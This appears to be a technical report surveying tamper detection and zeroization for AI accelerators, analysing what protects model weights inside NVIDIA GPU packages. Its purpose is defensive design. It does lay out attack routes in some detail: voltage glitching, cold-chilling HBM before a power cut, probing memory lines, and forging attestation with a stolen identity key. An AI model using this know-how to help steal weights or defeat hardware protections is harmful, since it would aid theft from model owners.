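Staat and colleagues tried to protect a whole server without a mesh. Their anti-tamper radio has two antennas inside a metal case. One sends a signal and the other receives it after it has bounced around the case. The system compares the received signal with a reference recorded when the case was known to be intact. Opening the lid, moving a cable or inserting a needle changes the received signal.

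They measured signal strength at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz. For each frequency, they compared the current strength a with the reference strength b using

d = 1 − 2ab/(a² + b²)

and averaged the results. The formula gives 0 when the strengths are equal and 0.2 when one is twice the other, whether the signal is strong or weak, so faint frequencies count as much as loud ones. The system raises an alarm when the average passes a threshold.

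The team built a robot that lowered needles through a grid of holes in the lid. In an empty aluminum box, the radio reliably detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm deep. The team then tested a running Dell server with fans, two processors and a lid full of holes. For ten days, they alternated the processors between idle and full load while the robot inserted a needle 1 mm thick to a depth of 40 mm. With the threshold set so that normal operation never caused an alarm, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. When radio chips costing less than five dollars replaced the laboratory instrument, the system detected the needle at 90 to 108 positions.

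These results are good for a first attempt, but they overstate the coverage. The robot could reach the inside of the server through 170 holes, and the team limited the long test to the region that the antennas covered well. Metal parts blocked the signal elsewhere. The signal is also weak within about a quarter of a wavelength of any wall, or roughly 1 to 3.5 cm at these frequencies, in a case only 9 cm high. The team acknowledges that the underside of the main circuit board would presumably be open to attack. More antennas could help with the blocked regions, but fixing the weakness near the walls would need a different design.

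The prototype is also slow. One measurement took about a quarter of a second, and the prototype averaged ten of them, so an alarm could come about 2.5 seconds after the needle went in. The cheap chips took almost three times as long. The team expects engineers could shorten this delay. They did not test plastic probes with a thin wire inside, which would disturb the radio waves less than a metal needle. They also did not test the wide swings of temperature and humidity a server meets during shipping. Like a mesh, the radio needs a battery, because any break in monitoring would leave time for an attack.

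In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to make the method more practical, since using 7 GHz of the radio spectrum, as the original did, may conflict with regulations. In a desktop computer with 250 holes in its lid, their system detected a 0.3 mm needle everywhere using the full 7 GHz, but missed 77.2% of insertions using only 20 MHz. They added a panel of 64 small reflectors, each with two electronic settings, which changes the pattern of echoes inside the case. Depending on the settings, the system missed 36% to 70% of needles, and the team found a way to choose good settings without knowing where an intruder would insert one.

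The fan caused more trouble. With random reflector settings and the fan off, the 20 MHz system missed about 24% of needles without false alarms. Turning on the fan produced false alarms in 83% of normal measurements. Raising the threshold removed the false alarms, but the system then missed 77% of needles. When the team chose reflector settings that reduced the fan's effect, the system missed 22.8% with no false alarms. An HSM maker still would not accept that miss rate. A server full of GPUs also needs far more airflow than a desktop, and nobody has tested the radio system in one.

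An intruder who knows exactly how a needle changes the echoes could, in principle, transmit a signal that cancels the change. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues simulated this attack under assumptions that favored the intruder, who could feed the signal directly into the receiver. The attack worked against fixed echoes. When the system changed its reflectors to secret settings, the intruder had to use an average signal, and at a bandwidth of 320 MHz the system missed fewer than 10% of the needles. Because the settings must stay secret, the radio and its controller have to sit inside the region they protect, though both were outside the case in the experiments.

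The same group describes two related proposals for monitoring the electronics themselves. One measures the impedance of the lines between a processor and its neighboring chips, which changes when someone attaches a probe. The other measures the power supply network of a programmable chip and can detect someone polishing its package. The second technique could suit a GPU package, which has no room for a radio.

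### A mesh that spins

Götte and Scheuermann observed that most designs use ever finer sensors to detect ever smaller disturbances. In the journal version of *Can't Touch This* (2022), they propose rotating the mesh quickly around the protected computer instead. A probe can pass through a stationary mesh by one small hole, but it would repeatedly hit the tracks of a spinning mesh unless the intruder built a tool that rotated with it. The mesh can therefore be coarse and cheap.

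The obvious attack is to stop the rotation first. Götte and Scheuermann explain that an accelerometer on the rotating part easily detects this, because anything moving in a circle accelerates toward the center by ω²r, where ω is the rate of rotation and r is the distance from the axis. Staat and colleagues give the speed as more than 500 revolutions per minute. At 500, a sensor 10 cm from the axis measures about 28 times the acceleration of gravity. Slowing the mesh by 10% reduces that to about 23, a difference a cheap sensor can easily detect. Götte and Scheuermann built a prototype with a mesh made from ordinary printed circuit boards and an accelerometer designed for cars, and concluded that even this gave a useful level of security.

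The motion helps least near the axis, where the mesh moves slowest. At 500 revolutions per minute, the mesh travels at about half a meter per second 1 cm from the axis, a tenth of its speed at 10 cm. Power and data also have to reach the computer inside the spinning shell, and the shell's bearings and motor can wear out, which would cause a false alarm.

These problems grow with size. A shell wide enough for a server might have a radius of 40 cm. At the same rotation rate, its rim would move at 21 meters per second and experience an outward pull of 112 times gravity. Slowing the shell would reduce these forces but give an intruder more time between passes. The published evidence comes from a proof-of-concept prototype, and a server-sized version is still only an idea.

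### Where tamper sensing has failed

In 2021, Staat and colleagues knew of no published attack that had defeated a state-of-the-art HSM in the real world. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because makers keep their designs secret, successful thieves have no reason to publish, and few academics work on the subject. Ross Anderson, the Cambridge security researcher, examined the 4758 and judged its physical protection to be good. Johannes Obermaier and Vincent Immler took apart two HSMs and described possible weaknesses, but did not extract a key.

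The published failures mostly involve simpler devices whose sensors did not cover everything that mattered. In 2008, Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Anderson attacked two models of the terminals on which shoppers enter their PINs. With access to a terminal and a needle-like probe, they got past the tamper protection and obtained card details and PINs. They subtitled their paper *System-Level Failures of Tamper Proofing*, attributing the failures to the design as a whole. Researchers have also recovered disk-encryption keys from computers by tapping the connection to the security chip that stores them. The chip may have been well protected, but the key left it unencrypted. An accelerator whose package is secure but whose connections are exposed has the same problem.

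Sensor coverage matters within a chip as well. In 2013, Clemens Helfmeier and colleagues got around the tamper detection of integrated circuits by attacking from the back of the silicon, which the sensors on the front did not protect. The attack requires a laboratory and spare chips.

People can also switch off a working sensor, as the VISA module's service engineer could. IBM removed this option from its recent cards, which have no maintenance role or maintenance interface, so nobody can repair them.

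An attack through a software flaw leaves the envelope intact, so it sets off no alarm. In 2002, Richard Clayton and Mike Bond of Cambridge University described extracting keys from a 4758 that ran IBM's banking software. They needed about ten minutes of insider access to the card's commands and a $995 circuit board. IBM's guarantee for the card had always allowed for this. Under that guarantee, a certified key belongs either to the stated application on an untampered card or to someone who got it because that application revealed it. A sealed accelerator would need the same caveat, since the software that serves a model is much larger than an HSM's and has many more ways to leak.

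A third kind of leak comes from timing and requires no hole or bug. If a computation takes longer for some keys than for others, an observer outside the module can learn something about the key by timing it. IBM closed this leak in the second version of the 4758 with a math engine that always takes the same time. According to the 4769 and 4770 policies, the cards have no mechanisms against attacks beyond those the standard covers. A buyer worried about an intruder measuring a card's power consumption, for instance, cannot rely on the Level 4 certificate to determine whether the card resists that attack.

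## What happens after the alarm

When a sensor trips, the module has to zeroize its secrets before the intruder can reach them. An HSM finishes in under a millisecond because it is designed to have very little to erase. An accelerator has tens of gigabytes of unencrypted data to clear, which it could overwrite in a few hundredths of a second, but only while the chip still has power and works properly.

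### One small key

The IBM 4770 keeps its long-term secrets, including the private key it uses to prove its identity, in flash memory. Because flash keeps data without power and is slow to erase, IBM encrypts these secrets with AES and stores the AES key in a small battery-backed memory built for fast erasure. Customers' keys can leave the card for storage on the host computer, but only in encrypted form. When the envelope detects a penetration, the card clears the small memory in under a millisecond, along with its working memory. The encrypted secrets remain in flash, but nobody can decrypt them.

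Cryptech, a project that publishes an open HSM design, uses the same arrangement. Its tamper circuit erases a memory of about 1,024 bits that holds the master key for the whole key store.

Erasing so little is enough because guessing the key would take too long. The longest standard AES key has 256 bits, or 32 bytes, which allows about 10^77 possible keys. A machine that tested a billion billion keys every second would need about 2 × 10^51 years, on average, to find the right one. Erasing the key also immediately and permanently makes encrypted data outside the module's reach unreadable, including any copy of the host's disk that an intruder made weeks earlier.

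Erasing the key fails to protect it if another copy survives somewhere the alarm does not clear, such as a processor register. The owner still needs a backup in case of a false alarm. IBM's card can export a wrapping key (a key that encrypts other keys) in several parts, so that a set number of administrators can rebuild it together and a smaller group learns nothing about it. With this backup, the owner keeps the keys even if a false alarm destroys the card.

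Smith and Weingart (1999), in *Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor*, explain how the 4758 clears its memory. The memory is static RAM (SRAM), which needs constant power to hold data. The alarm connects the memory's power supply to ground. It also electrically disconnects the data, address and control lines, since current entering through them could keep the memory powered. They preferred this to overwriting the memory because it does not depend on the processor, which an intruder may already have disabled.

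After an alarm the 4770 never works again, because its startup code cannot finish without the erased secrets. Some alarms have accidental causes, such as cold storage or a clumsy battery change, and Smith and Weingart designed a way for a trusted authority to revive a card after one. A card without secrets cannot prove that it is the original and not a rebuilt copy, so their procedure left the revived card without a certified identity, so that any new certificate could carry a warning. IBM's support team decided not to offer revival.

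### Data that outlasts erasure

Data remanence is the survival of data in memory after an attempt to erase it. SRAM can keep its contents at low temperatures even when its power supply is shorted to ground, and ionizing radiation can have the same effect. Without a safeguard, an intruder could chill a module, cut through its envelope and still find the keys in memory after the alarm went off. The 4758 therefore erases its memory when the temperature falls below a preset level, while erasure still works. The 4770's limit of −38 °C presumably has the same purpose.

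Memory can also retain traces of a value it has held for a long time, an effect called imprinting. A master key is especially vulnerable because it may stay in the same cells for years. The 4758's software periodically flips every stored bit so that no cell holds the same value for too long.

### Overwriting a GPU's memory

The time needed to overwrite HBM is its capacity divided by the speed at which the GPU can write to it. The H100's HBM transfers about 3 terabytes per second, according to Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on building verification hardware into AI accelerators. Overwriting 80 GB at that speed takes

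80 GB ÷ 3,000 GB/s ≈ 0.027 s, or 27 milliseconds.

A server with eight H100s takes no longer to overwrite its memory than a single H100, because each GPU overwrites its own. Newer packages hold more data but also write faster. NVIDIA's B300, from the Blackwell generation, has 288 GB of memory and a peak speed of 8 terabytes per second, so a full overwrite would take 36 milliseconds at that speed. Real transfers run somewhat below peak speed, so these are minimum times.

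An intruder can do little in 27 milliseconds, because a drill that advances 1 mm per second moves less than 0.03 mm in that time. A slow sensor would give the intruder much longer, as with the prototype radio system, which took about 2.5 seconds to raise an alarm.

Overwriting depends on the GPU having power, a running clock, a functioning memory controller and something to issue the writes. An intruder could prevent it by crashing the GPU or unplugging the server before touching the enclosure. IBM avoided this kind of dependence. A sealed accelerator would need its own store of energy and a separate circuit that can start the overwriting regardless of what software is running.

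At 1,200 watts, the figure Petrie and Aarne give for NVIDIA's B200, 40 milliseconds of work takes only 48 joules, which capacitors or a small battery inside the enclosure could supply. The module could then treat any loss of outside power as an alarm. In an ordinary power failure, the operator would lose only the time it takes to reload the model.

### Cutting the power instead

Cutting the power can erase memory without a working processor, but it clears HBM slowly. HBM is a form of DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge on a capacitor behind a transistor. The charge leaks away gradually, so the memory controller has to refresh every cell many times a second. Shorting the power supply to ground clears SRAM quickly, but it leaves DRAM's capacitors charged because their transistors are switched off.

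The closest published figures for HBM come from chips that still had power but received no refresh. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023) describes tests on six HBM2 chips, an older generation than the H100's memory. The experimenters were studying read disturbance and needed to know how many bits would be lost without it. They wrote a pattern to the memory, waited, read it back and repeated this five times, counting a cell as faulty if it failed at least once. The table applies their average error rates to the 80 GB of an H100, assuming errors are independent.

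| Time without refresh | Bits lost | Wrong bits in 80 GB | 16-bit weights with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.8 milliseconds | 0% | none | none |
| 1.17 seconds | 0.013% | 83 million | 0.2% |
| 10.53 seconds | 0.134% | 860 million | 2% |

After ten seconds, about 98% of the weights would still be exactly right. Error correction would recover many of the others. A common code repairs one wrong bit in each 64-bit word, and at the ten-second error rate fewer than one word in 200 would have more than one wrong bit.

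*Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) reports that 24 ordinary DRAM chips at room temperature lost no data until the refresh interval reached one second.

A real power cut would probably erase HBM somewhat faster than the table suggests. In a test without refresh, the wires that connect each column of cells stay at half the supply voltage. After a power cut they would fall toward zero, which pulls charge out of the cells more strongly. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) measured this effect by repeatedly opening one row of memory so that the column wires stayed at zero volts nearly all the time. In HBM2 chips, this caused 1.6 times as many errors over one second as withholding refresh alone, and 2.4 times as many over four seconds. If a power cut had a similar effect, most of the data would still last for seconds. These tests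 did not cover the other voltage changes inside the chip when it loses power.

Temperature makes a much bigger difference. The failure rate of 368 chips of LPDDR4, a type of DRAM common in phones, rose 7- to 13-fold for every 10 °C of warming, depending on the manufacturer, according to *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022). If HBM behaves similarly, cooling it by 20 °C would reduce the errors after a given time roughly a hundredfold.

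*Lest We Remember*, by Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, showed that DRAM keeps its contents for several seconds after power is cut, even at room temperature and outside the computer. Thieves can exploit this, and the team used such methods to recover disk-encryption keys from laptops. According to Teller's blog post about the work, memory cooled with liquid nitrogen had lost only 0.17% of its data after an hour outside the machine.

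Data in HBM is harder to steal this way because nobody can unplug the memory from the package. A thief would have to open the package very quickly or restart the GPU with software that reads the old contents. Firmware that overwrites HBM at every start would prevent the restart attack if the thief cannot replace the firmware.

A hot GPU also helps the defender, because heat makes data in unpowered memory decay faster. But the company that runs the building controls the GPU's cooling and could chill the memory before cutting the power. IBM's limit of −38 °C would be far too low to detect this. A sealed accelerator would need to raise the alarm if its HBM fell well below its normal running temperature while it still held weights. The safest response is then to overwrite the memory before cutting the power, and to cut the power anyway if overwriting fails.

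### Encrypting the memory

An accelerator could avoid most of these problems by encrypting everything it writes to HBM with a key that never leaves the GPU die. An alarm would then only have to erase the 32-byte key, as in an HSM, and it would no longer matter how long the HBM kept its contents. The key could sit in SRAM, which the alarm could clear by shorting the SRAM's power supply. Published accounts conflict on whether any of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips encrypt their HBM. Encryption could take up a substantial share of a GPU's computing power, which Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate at 11% for an H100.

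Even with encryption, data in use would remain unencrypted on the die. But the caches and registers that hold it are small and fast, so an alarm could clear them much more easily than 80 GB of HBM. The temperature limit would then have to protect the SRAM, as it does in IBM's cards.

Cutting power cannot erase the H100's identity key, because the key is stored in fuses. IBM's card encrypts its identity key, so the key is lost with everything else when the alarm clears the small memory. If a laboratory extracted an H100's identity key after an alarm, it could impersonate a genuine GPU until NVIDIA learned of the theft and revoked the certificate. A chip maker could add a circuit that overwrites the key by burning the remaining fuses when an alarm sounds. It could also store the key encrypted, as IBM does, but then the module would need a battery or a secret derived from its enclosure.

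### Erasing secrets or disabling the chip

Petrie and Aarne propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, in which a trusted processor on or near the accelerator checks that the accelerator's owner follows agreed rules, such as a treaty limit on the size of training runs. Their problem differs from IBM's because the chip's holder might not want to steal anything, only to keep using the chip after removing the part that enforces the rules.

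Erasing secrets does not necessarily stop this. The response therefore depends on what the enclosure is for:

- If inspectors only need to verify how someone used the chip in the past, tamper evidence is enough, as long as tampering with many devices would not go unnoticed.
- If the enclosure protects confidential data, an alarm must erase the data and the keys. Others also need to learn about the alarm so that nobody trusts the device again. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal and that someone investigate any that fall silent.
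- If the enclosure enforces rules about future use, an alarm must permanently disable the accelerator before the intruder can get around the rules.

An HSM is valuable for its keys and certified identity, so an IBM card that can no longer start after tampering is worth little to a thief. Code enforces this, though, and the card's arithmetic circuits are undamaged. A GPU is valuable mainly for such circuits, so an intruder has a strong reason to bypass a startup check.

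Erasing a key can disable the chip if that key encrypts something the chip needs to run, such as its firmware, and is erased when someone opens the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated opponent. A single unencrypted copy of the firmware would unlock every captured device, and one employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Erasing a weight-encryption key doesn't have this weakness unless the owner's own copy leaks.

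### Destroying the chip

Petrie and Aarne describe three ways for an alarm to physically destroy an accelerator. In the one that is easiest to add to existing accelerators, charged capacitors could send an excessive voltage through critical components. This needs only simple additions to existing circuits and no change to the main die.

Antifuses are tiny switches that start open and, once closed, stay closed. A chip designed to depend on many of them would permanently stop working if an alarm closed the wrong ones. Petrie and Aarne consider this highly effective, but the chip maker has to include the antifuses from the start. The third option, which they call more experimental, is a reactive material on the chip that would produce enough heat to destroy it.

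A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), proposed placing a small commercial explosive in the GPU's heatsink. The speaker argued that physical destruction gives stronger guarantees than zeroization, and that an existing industrial product would be cheaper and better proven than a custom-made one. A manufacturer could also fit the device at the factory to protect chips during shipping, when there might be no weights to erase. Some of the trials destroyed the GPU, but others did not.

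The main objection is safety. The proposal itself lists permits for storage and handling, staff training, shipping approval and disposal among the requirements. It describes the approach as suitable for immediate deployment but leaves the design and certification of a safe container to future work. False alarms like those Smith and Weingart describe would also be more dangerous, because a cold warehouse that could ruin an IBM card could instead set off an explosion that injures a worker or starts a fire.

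Legal liability or insurance could rule out explosives before engineering problems do. Courts in several countries have held people liable for traps that injured intruders, and a judge may treat a device meant to destroy hardware much the same way if it hurts somebody. A data center's insurer might refuse to cover a building with explosives in its servers, or charge heavily for it. Capacitors and antifuses carry much less of this risk, since the damage can stay inside the chip.

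All of these methods make false alarms more expensive, because the owner loses the hardware instead of just reloading a model. Petrie and Aarne list rare false positives among their design goals. They also point out that enclosures with several accelerators are probably quicker to develop, but a single false alarm could disable every accelerator inside.

If the alarm disables the GPU die before the HBM beside it is erased, nothing can overwrite that memory, and the weights may stay readable for several seconds. A module that has to do both should spend the first few tens of milliseconds erasing, then disable the chip.

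## What protects data inside a GPU package

NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts data outside the GPU package and relies on access control inside it. Model weights reach an H100 encrypted, and the GPU decrypts them and keeps them unencrypted in HBM while the model is loaded. Circuits on the GPU die stop software and other devices from reading that memory, but they cannot stop a probe that touches the memory's wiring directly, and NVIDIA documents no sensor that would detect one.

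### The path into an H100

To load a block of weights, the owner's virtual machine encrypts it with 256-bit AES-GCM, which also produces an authentication tag, a short code that exposes any change to the data. It puts the result in a bounce buffer, an area of server memory that both the GPU and the hypervisor can read. A copy engine, one of the GPU's circuits for moving data, fetches the block over PCIe, checks the tag, decrypts the block and writes it to HBM. Results return by the same route, and the copy engine encrypts them before they leave the GPU.

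Each message also uses a 96-bit number that never repeats under the same key, so sending the same weights twice produces different traffic. Both ends keep their own count, as Nertney explains. If an attacker records a message and sends it again, the GPU rejects it because its count has already advanced. Server processors encrypt main memory without such a counter, and TEE.fail exploits this weakness.

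Gu and colleagues modified NVIDIA's open-source driver to log these exchanges and found that the virtual machine and the GPU derive 44 keys from one shared secret. The copy engines use 32 of them, because each of the eight engines has two keys for the operating system and two for ordinary programs, one for each direction of travel.

Decrypted data goes into what NVIDIA calls the compute protected region. This region can take up about 90% of the GPU's memory, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study. That would be about 72 GB of an H100's 80 GB. The server's main processor cannot read the region over PCIe. Once a circuit has read from the region, any attempt it makes to access memory outside it causes a fault. Only engines that encrypt their output can move data out.

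In confidential mode, the GPU also hides most of its control registers, the small memory cells that configure it. Gu and colleagues read the whole 16 MB window through which a server controls an H100, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned data. With it on, only 1,042 did, and nearly all the others returned zero. NVIDIA has not published what those 1,042 registers do, and the team called on the company to explain them.

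Refusing unauthorized requests is a strong defense against a hostile hypervisor, which can reach the GPU only by sending it requests. But the weights still cross the silicon interposer unencrypted every time the GPU reads them, and an attacker who probes those wires doesn't need to send the GPU a request.

### Identity, firmware and reset

The other protections depend on the private identity key in each H100's fuses, which only SEC2, a small security processor on the die, can read. The GPU signs attestation reports with a separate key, which it produces by mixing a fused secret with measurements of its firmware. A GPU running altered firmware would therefore produce a different key.

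NVIDIA has tightened control over firmware across several GPU generations. The V100 checked that its firmware was authentic, the T4 added encryption to make the firmware harder to study, and the Ampere generation added an external microcontroller that can reject revoked versions. On H100 boards with this microcontroller, made by Microchip, both the microcontroller and the GPU's boot code check the first piece of firmware. Each stage then checks the signature of the next, and the hardware prevents changes to loaded firmware until the next reset.

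In confidential mode, the GPU disables JTAG, a standard debugging port that can expose a chip's internal state. It also turns off its performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing, and gives the server's management controller only basic information about the card's health.

An attacker who holds the machine can switch confidential mode off, but that requires a reset. During the reset, the GPU locks its memory until its firmware has overwritten the HBM, the registers and the on-die SRAM. The firmware must carry NVIDIA's signature, so the attacker cannot easily substitute a version that skips the overwriting. The session keys also disappear when the GPU resets or the virtual machine shuts down.

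Gu and colleagues found a smaller weakness in how memory is overwritten during normal operation, when a program frees it. The driver signs its commands to erase that memory, so a hostile server cannot alter them. But the signal that reports completion is unprotected, and an attacker could tamper with it. The team did not demonstrate data theft this way.

All of these protections respond to commands, resets or the virtual machine shutting down. NVIDIA describes none that respond to physical damage to the package.

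### Basic and sophisticated attacks

In his 2023 white paper, Nertney puts "basic physical attacks" in scope and "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope, without defining either term. His one example of a basic attack is a bus interposer on a PCIe or main-memory connection. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) extends the document to the Blackwell generation and keeps both categories.

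Gu and colleagues interpret the out-of-scope category to include decapsulation, which means removing the package material to expose the chips. The status of a range of other attacks is unclear. For example, without opening the package, an attacker could solder a wire to the voltage regulator on the circuit board and briefly lower the GPU's voltage while it checks a firmware signature. If the timing is right, the chip may skip the check. This attack takes skill but little money.

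In 2021, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin used voltage faults to take control of the security processor in AMD's server chips and extract keys that let them forge attestation reports. The attack does not carry over directly to the H100, which has a different design, but it shows that a data-center processor with signed firmware can be vulnerable to someone with physical access and inexpensive equipment.

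### The package against FIPS 140-3

The table compares the H100 package with the physical requirements of FIPS 140-3. "Undocumented" means that NVIDIA's published account of its confidential mode does not describe the protection. The protection may still exist, since chip makers often keep such details secret to avoid helping attackers.

| Requirement | Level | H100 package |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque covering | 2 | Met for the certified boundary |
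| Evidence of opening | 2 | Met for the certified boundary |
| Hard enclosure that resists probing | 3 | Undocumented |
| Sensor for intrusion | 3 for covers, 4 for the whole enclosure | Undocumented |
| Power for the sensor when unplugged | 3 | Absent |
| Response to abnormal voltage and temperature | 3 by circuit or test, 4 by circuit | Undocumented as a security feature |
| Protection against induced faults | 4 | Undocumented |
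| Erasure on intrusion | 3 for covers, 4 for the whole enclosure | Undocumented |

The H100's Level 2 certificate is the evidence for the first two rows. But if the certified boundary covers only a security block on the die, the laboratory had no reason to examine the HBM, and the certificate would not show whether the weights are protected.

An ordinary GPU package is likely to hide its contents and show signs of tampering. Its chips sit in solid material with no vents, and grinding that material away leaves obvious marks. But a cooler covers the package in normal use, and a remote customer never sees it. The damage would be useful evidence only if someone removed the cooler and inspected the package.

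The same solid construction should resist simple probes, but a Level 2 certificate does not show that the package would pass the Level 3 hardness test.

The package might need a sensor at Level 4, depending on whether a laboratory classifies it as one chip or several. NVIDIA could argue that it is effectively one component, but an attacker would want to reach the wiring between the GPU die and the memory stacks.

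If the H100 did need a sensor, powering it would be a serious problem. The standard requires the response circuit to work for as long as the module holds unprotected keys. An H100 holds its identity key from the day NVIDIA burns it into the fuses, so the sensor would need power even during shipping and storage. The package has no power source of its own, so NVIDIA would have to add a battery or protect the key with a secret derived from the enclosure.

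GPUs slow down or shut off to protect their hardware when they overheat, and this could meet part of the temperature requirement. But an attacker trying to steal the weights would be more likely to chill the package, and NVIDIA documents no low-temperature limit that triggers erasure.

Some secure chips include glitch detectors, small circuits that raise an alarm when the voltage or clock changes abruptly. NVIDIA may have built these into its GPUs too, but a customer could not rely on them without knowing which disturbances they detect and how the GPU responds.

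### Reading HBM in an opened package

A thief trying to steal the weights would probably have to open the package while the GPU was running. The cooler is in the way, and an H100 needs it under load, when it can draw up to 700 watts. The company that runs the server can make this easier by pausing the virtual machine, which would leave the GPU nearly idle and producing much less heat while the memory kept refreshing the weights.

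The thief would next have to expose the wires between the GPU die and the memory without breaking them. An H100 has five active HBM stacks, each with 1,024 data lines, or 5,120 in total. At a combined 3 terabytes per second, each line carries about 4.7 billion bits per second. Touching a line with a probe changes its electrical properties, which can corrupt the signal and crash the GPU. The thief would also need to tap some of the address and command lines to work out which part of memory each bit came from.

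The thief could copy the weights by recording the 5,120 data lines one at a time with a single probe, because the weights never change while the model is running and the GPU rereads them for each piece of output. If each placement took ten minutes, one probe working continuously would need about 36 days, and ten probes would need less than four. The GPU would have to process at least a few requests during each recording, and the thief could send these as an ordinary customer.

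A user's prompt is much harder to steal this way. It is usually in memory only briefly, so a thief would have to record many lines at once to get all of it. The package therefore protects users' data better than it protects weights.

HBM stacks also have test ports, which manufacturers use to find defects. If a GPU maker left one reachable from outside the package, an attacker might be able to read the memory without cutting anything open. Disabling the GPU's JTAG interface might not close this separate path. A buyer could ask NVIDIA whether any of the package's external contacts connect to such a port.

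No well-known publication demonstrates reading HBM in an opened, running GPU. In the 2025 version of their paper, Gu and colleagues called decapsulation "highly impractical". In the later version, they argue instead that it risks destroying the chip. Neither version reports or cites an attempt. Their judgment is plausible and informed, but it is not based on a measured failure rate.

### Stealing the identity instead

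A laboratory may find the identity key easier to steal than the weights, because it can work on an unpowered chip. It would still have to locate the fuses and read them with specialized equipment, perhaps after defeating protections that NVIDIA does not describe.

A thief who extracted the fused secret could build a fake GPU that passed attestation. The thief already controls the server and can connect any device to the owner's virtual machine. The fake would present the stolen GPU's genuine certificates. The thief could use the secret to derive the attestation key for approved firmware, then use that key to sign a report containing the measurements NVIDIA publishes for that firmware. The virtual machine would accept the report, agree on session keys with the fake and send it the weights, which the thief could decrypt without opening another package.

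The fake would look genuine until NVIDIA learned of the theft and revoked the certificate. Checking whether the same GPU appeared in two places at once would not expose it, because the real GPU would be in pieces in the laboratory. The attack would cost one GPU plus the laboratory work, and the stolen identity would work for every model sent to the fake. The fuses should therefore concern an owner at least as much as the HBM, although NVIDIA's published threat model does not separate the two.

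### How far to trust the package

The package protects data well enough for many customers. An H100 has no connector between its die and its HBM where a technician or intruder could attach a bus interposer, so NVIDIA can treat that memory as safe from common attack tools. Even a well-funded thief has easier options, such as bribing an employee, finding a software flaw or attacking the server's main memory. Research designs for confidential GPUs have assumed since at least 2018 that attackers cannot reach memory inside the package, which was sensible while simpler attacks remained possible.

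The strongest argument that a GPU package protects its data is that an attacker runs a high risk of destroying the package. That risk protects a key in an HSM much better than it protects model weights. An HSM may hold the only accessible copy of a key, in which case an attacker who destroys the HSM loses the key. A popular model runs on many GPUs at once, so if a thief ruins one, the others still hold the same weights, and the owner may even load another copy onto the replacement.

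If only one attempt in 20 left the GPU working with its memory exposed, a thief would ruin an average of 19 GPUs for every success. Stealing a model split across eight GPUs would take eight successes, or about 160 attempts. That would be far too expensive for most criminals but affordable for a state or a company that already owns thousands of GPUs. The real success rate could be much lower than one in 20, but nobody has published a figure.

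The owner would also struggle to notice that a package had been opened. An attestation report contains 64 measurements of firmware and configuration, none of which is documented to cover the package's physical condition, so an opened GPU that still worked could presumably pass attestation. If the attack broke the GPU, the damage would look like an ordinary hardware failure, which is common in large data centers.

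A model owner with enough bargaining power could require the data center to return every failed GPU for inspection. The package's fragility would then serve as tamper evidence, because an opened GPU would be hard to pass off as a normal failure. Inspection would not recover stolen weights, but the data center would have difficulty explaining 160 opened or missing GPUs. Spare GPUs would need inspection too, since a thief could extract an identity key from one that had never held the owner's model.

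### Blackwell and Rubin

NVIDIA's recent improvements mostly protect data traveling between packages. Nertney and Mandakolathur report that the H100's eight-GPU mode does not encrypt traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, so intermediate results cross the circuit board in readable form. This is a significant exception to the 2023 white paper's description of encryption on all paths into and out of the GPU. Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic.

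Blackwell can also encrypt PCIe traffic directly in hardware. If the server's main processor, firmware and drivers support it, the GPU then reads the virtual machine's protected memory without a bounce buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe this as available in some combinations but elsewhere call it a future option, so a buyer should confirm that a particular server has it.

These changes do not resolve the conflicting accounts of whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that encrypt "GPU memories", but this is weak evidence that it does, because Nertney used nearly the same words for the H100, whose HBM is not encrypted.

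NVIDIA says the next generation, Vera Rubin, is now in full production. Its main product is a rack of 72 GPUs, and NVIDIA describes confidential computing that covers the whole rack. According to NVIDIA, each GPU has up to 288 GB of HBM4, the newest type of HBM, with a peak bandwidth of 22 TB per second. A full rack can therefore hold nearly 21 TB of HBM.

VentureBeat reports that the Rubin rack "encrypts every bus" across its GPUs, main processors and NVLink connections. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes encryption only for data traveling between GPUs and main processors. Neither report establishes that Rubin encrypts traffic between a GPU die and its own HBM. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims protection for GPU memory, but access control alone could justify that claim, as it does for the H100.

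Encrypting HBM takes more circuitry as the memory gets faster. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so an H100 would have to process about 190 billion blocks per second at full memory speed. If one AES circuit handles a block per clock cycle at 2 GHz, the GPU would need about 94 of them. A Rubin GPU would need nearly 700. Checking the data for tampering as well would require still more circuitry or memory traffic. NVIDIA may eventually decide that the protection is worth the extra hardware, but faster memory makes it harder to justify.

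Attestation may be able to prove that a Rubin GPU has the right identity and approved firmware, but proving that nobody has opened its package would require a sensor whose state appeared in the attestation report. VentureBeat therefore overstates what attestation can do when it writes that hardware encryption can prove that an environment has not been tampered with.

### AMD, Google and Amazon

Other large accelerator makers have published less than NVIDIA about protecting data inside the package. AMD's best-known confidential computing features, including SEV-SNP, belong to its server processors. The SEV-TIO extension lets a protected virtual machine check a PCIe device before admitting it. This could help connect an accelerator securely, but it does not determine how the accelerator stores data in its own memory. VentureBeat contrasts NVIDIA's emphasis on confidential computing with AMD's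 emphasis on open standards for connecting chips in its Helios rack.

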